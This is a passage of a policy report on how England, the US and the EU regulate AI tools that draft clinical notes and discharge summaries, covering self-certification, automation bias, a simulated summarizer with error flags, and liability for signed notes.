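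NHS England makes the tool, and its staff confirmed the classification that lets a manufacturer certify its own product. The classification may well be correct, but it doesn't give doctors the outside assurance they had asked for.

A representative of the National Data Guardian, an official watchdog for health data, raised the concern that clinicians might check less carefully as they got used to the tool. The team said it would monitor use, audit samples and add controls if review times or editing patterns looked unsafe. The minutes give no thresholds for either.

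The tool's design reduces one of the risks by leaving clinicians to write the text about medication changes, the advice on when to seek help, and the account of what they told the patient. The invented patient's physician would have to explain the apixaban dose without a fluent draft to accept. Writing that explanation might prompt a decision about the dose, but the design wouldn't alert the physician that nobody had made one. It also wouldn't help with the nodule if the drafted part of the summary left it out.

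The trust reported time savings of 30% to 40%, better summaries and no clinical safety issues so far, based on audits after discharge and a performance study. These results are encouraging, but they come from the team that built the tool, and the minutes include neither error rates nor the study's methods. The results don't meet Brown's request for a published, independent evaluation.

A member from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, raised the risk that, without an approved tool, clinicians may turn to AI products that the NHS doesn't control. This is a good reason to provide a tool, but it doesn't settle how much evidence of safety a national rollout needs.

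Three months later, in July, the MHRA issued guidance that moved away from what the doctors wanted. Under it, a voice product that drafts discharge summaries falls outside medical device law. The NHS tool works from written notes, so the guidance applies to it only by analogy, and NHS England doesn't appear to have announced any change to the tool's Class I status.

### A simulated tool with a list of points to check

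NHS England has also tried something close to flags, in a simulated summarizer rather than the Chelsea and Westminster tool. It built this for the AI Airlock, an MHRA program for testing ways to regulate AI. The simulation used synthetic data, according to NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026).

NHS England's own account of the project, in MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies for publication*, describes how the tool works.

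1. A language model copies relevant quotes from the clinical notes, and the software checks that the wording matches.
2. The model writes each section of the summary from those quotes.
3. A separate request to a model produces a list of points to check, such as possible errors in the summary or inconsistencies in the notes.
4. The user sees the summary, the list and the notes together, and can accept each section, send it for editing or have a clinician rewrite it.

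A list like this could show the physician that the invented patient's apixaban dose doesn't match her latest creatinine, but NHS England didn't test whether such a list helps clinicians catch errors. The team planned to test for over-reliance but dropped the test because time was short and the tool had no established users.

The project found that current guidance doesn't explicitly match the known failures of language models, including hallucination, omission and over-reliance, to the controls a manufacturer should have in place. A manufacturer can therefore acknowledge that its tool omits findings and still not learn from the guidance what it must do about the omissions.

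Most of the tests were about updates. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, explains that under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer agrees in advance which changes it may make without new approval. In the simulation, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the summaries more complete but less readable, so even an upgrade can change the reviewer's work.

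But the UK provisions for these plans cover only devices that an independent body oversees. They wouldn't apply to the simulated tool, which NHS England intended to self-certify as Class I, or to a drafting tool outside device law. Hospitals that use such tools have to rely on their contracts to learn about a new model and test it.

### Rules outside Britain

The US and the EU have binding rules that come closer to regulating how a system supports review, but they don't cover every documentation assistant. Guidance from professional and safety bodies covers more tools but isn't legally binding.

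| Source | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US law on clinical decision support | Yes | To stay outside device law, software that makes recommendations must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for them |
| US federal hospital rules | Yes | The person responsible for a service authenticates the entry in the record |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, 2025 | No | Hospitals test AI tools locally and monitor them in use |
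| Federation of State Medical Boards, 2024 | No | Physicians answer for their use of AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Developers design systems so that people can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2025 | No | Clinicians check what a scribe has written and watch for automation bias |

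The US condition that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for decision support recommendations favors a flag that shows its evidence over a bare warning. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias is more likely when a clinician has too little time to consider other information. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, but the independent review condition is set by law.

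An assistant that only drafts notes makes no recommendation, so this condition probably gives its vendor no reason to show sources. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) points out that the US has no national policy for AI that isn't a medical device.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than the British guidance because it makes human oversight part of the developer's job. A vendor would have to consider how a physician could recognize a bad draft, not just tell the physician to read it. But the article doesn't prescribe flags or source links, so vendors could comply in different ways.

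The Act's high-risk rules also may not apply to many scribes. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it, which generally means Class IIa or above. York gives August 2028 as the date when the Act will affect these devices. York also reports that companies sell scribes in the EU as Class IIa devices, as Class I devices and as products that aren't medical devices. Two similar scribes could therefore have different duties to support the physician's review.

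### Who should answer for a signed note?

There are good reasons to hold the signing clinician responsible. Only a clinician can decide which dose of apixaban the invented patient should take, and her primary care physician needs to know whom to ask about it. Hospitals already hold senior doctors responsible when they sign summaries that junior doctors wrote. A physician who wasn't responsible for the note might also check it less carefully, although no study seems to have tested how liability affects the review of AI drafts.

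Critics mostly accept that physicians should answer for their own decisions, but object to blaming them for software errors that people are bad at finding. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that automation bias and heavy workloads limit how well clinicians can oversee AI. Price expects medical schools to improve doctors' general knowledge of AI, but doesn't expect this to remove automation bias under pressure. The experiment with planted errors in patient messages supports Price's argument, since most of the physicians missed each error.

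According to the BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics of the MHRA's decision complained that it relies on doctors to assess the accuracy of AI scribes when they haven't been trained to do so. One of their concerns was that a scribe may compress the recording by discarding sound before transcribing it. A physician can't tell from the note what the software discarded.

Organizations that defend doctors against legal claims make a similar case. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong. She argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to control the risk. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports that doctors worry about being left responsible for errors in AI output.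 Both organizations have an interest in limiting doctors' liability, though their argument may still be right.

Which party could best have controlled the risk depends on the error. Suppose the invented patient goes home on the wrong dose of apixaban. If the draft showed both creatinine values and prompted the physician to decide, and the physician clicked the first option without reading, most of the responsibility would be the physician's. If nobody follows up her nodule because the assistant never received the CT report, the hospital and the vendor could have prevented the omission far more easily than the physician. If a new model started dropping incidental findings, the vendor might be the only one who knew that the model had changed.

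English law may not hold the doctor solely liable either. NHS England calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted", with few court cases so far. A hospital trust has a duty of care to its patients that it can't delegate, so it may have to pay a claim even if the supplier's product caused the error. NHS England advises trusts to set out their own and the supplier's responsibilities in the contract. However, a payment by the trust wouldn't settle whether the doctor had met professional standards.

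The most defensible arrangement would divide these duties by what each party controls. The physician would be responsible for the clinical decisions in the note. The vendor would be responsible for known faults, for undisclosed changes and for showing what the system couldn't establish. The hospital would have to give the system the right records, give physicians enough time to review and check signed notes for errors. Current guidance covers parts of this, but it states the clinician's duty to review far more clearly than the vendor's duty to make review possible.

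The UK may clarify who is liable when AI is used in health care. At an early meeting, members of the National AI Commission, a panel on regulating AI in health care, agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. The panel's final report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on September 10. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting them doesn't in itself create new legal duties.

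The National Commission recommended that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a product, when they design and test software and AI devices. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed the recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* and has begun investigating ambient scribes in hospitals. The MHRA could use the advice to ask manufacturers for evidence that clinicians find the errors in a draft. But if the advice covers only medical devices, it won't apply to most drafting tools.
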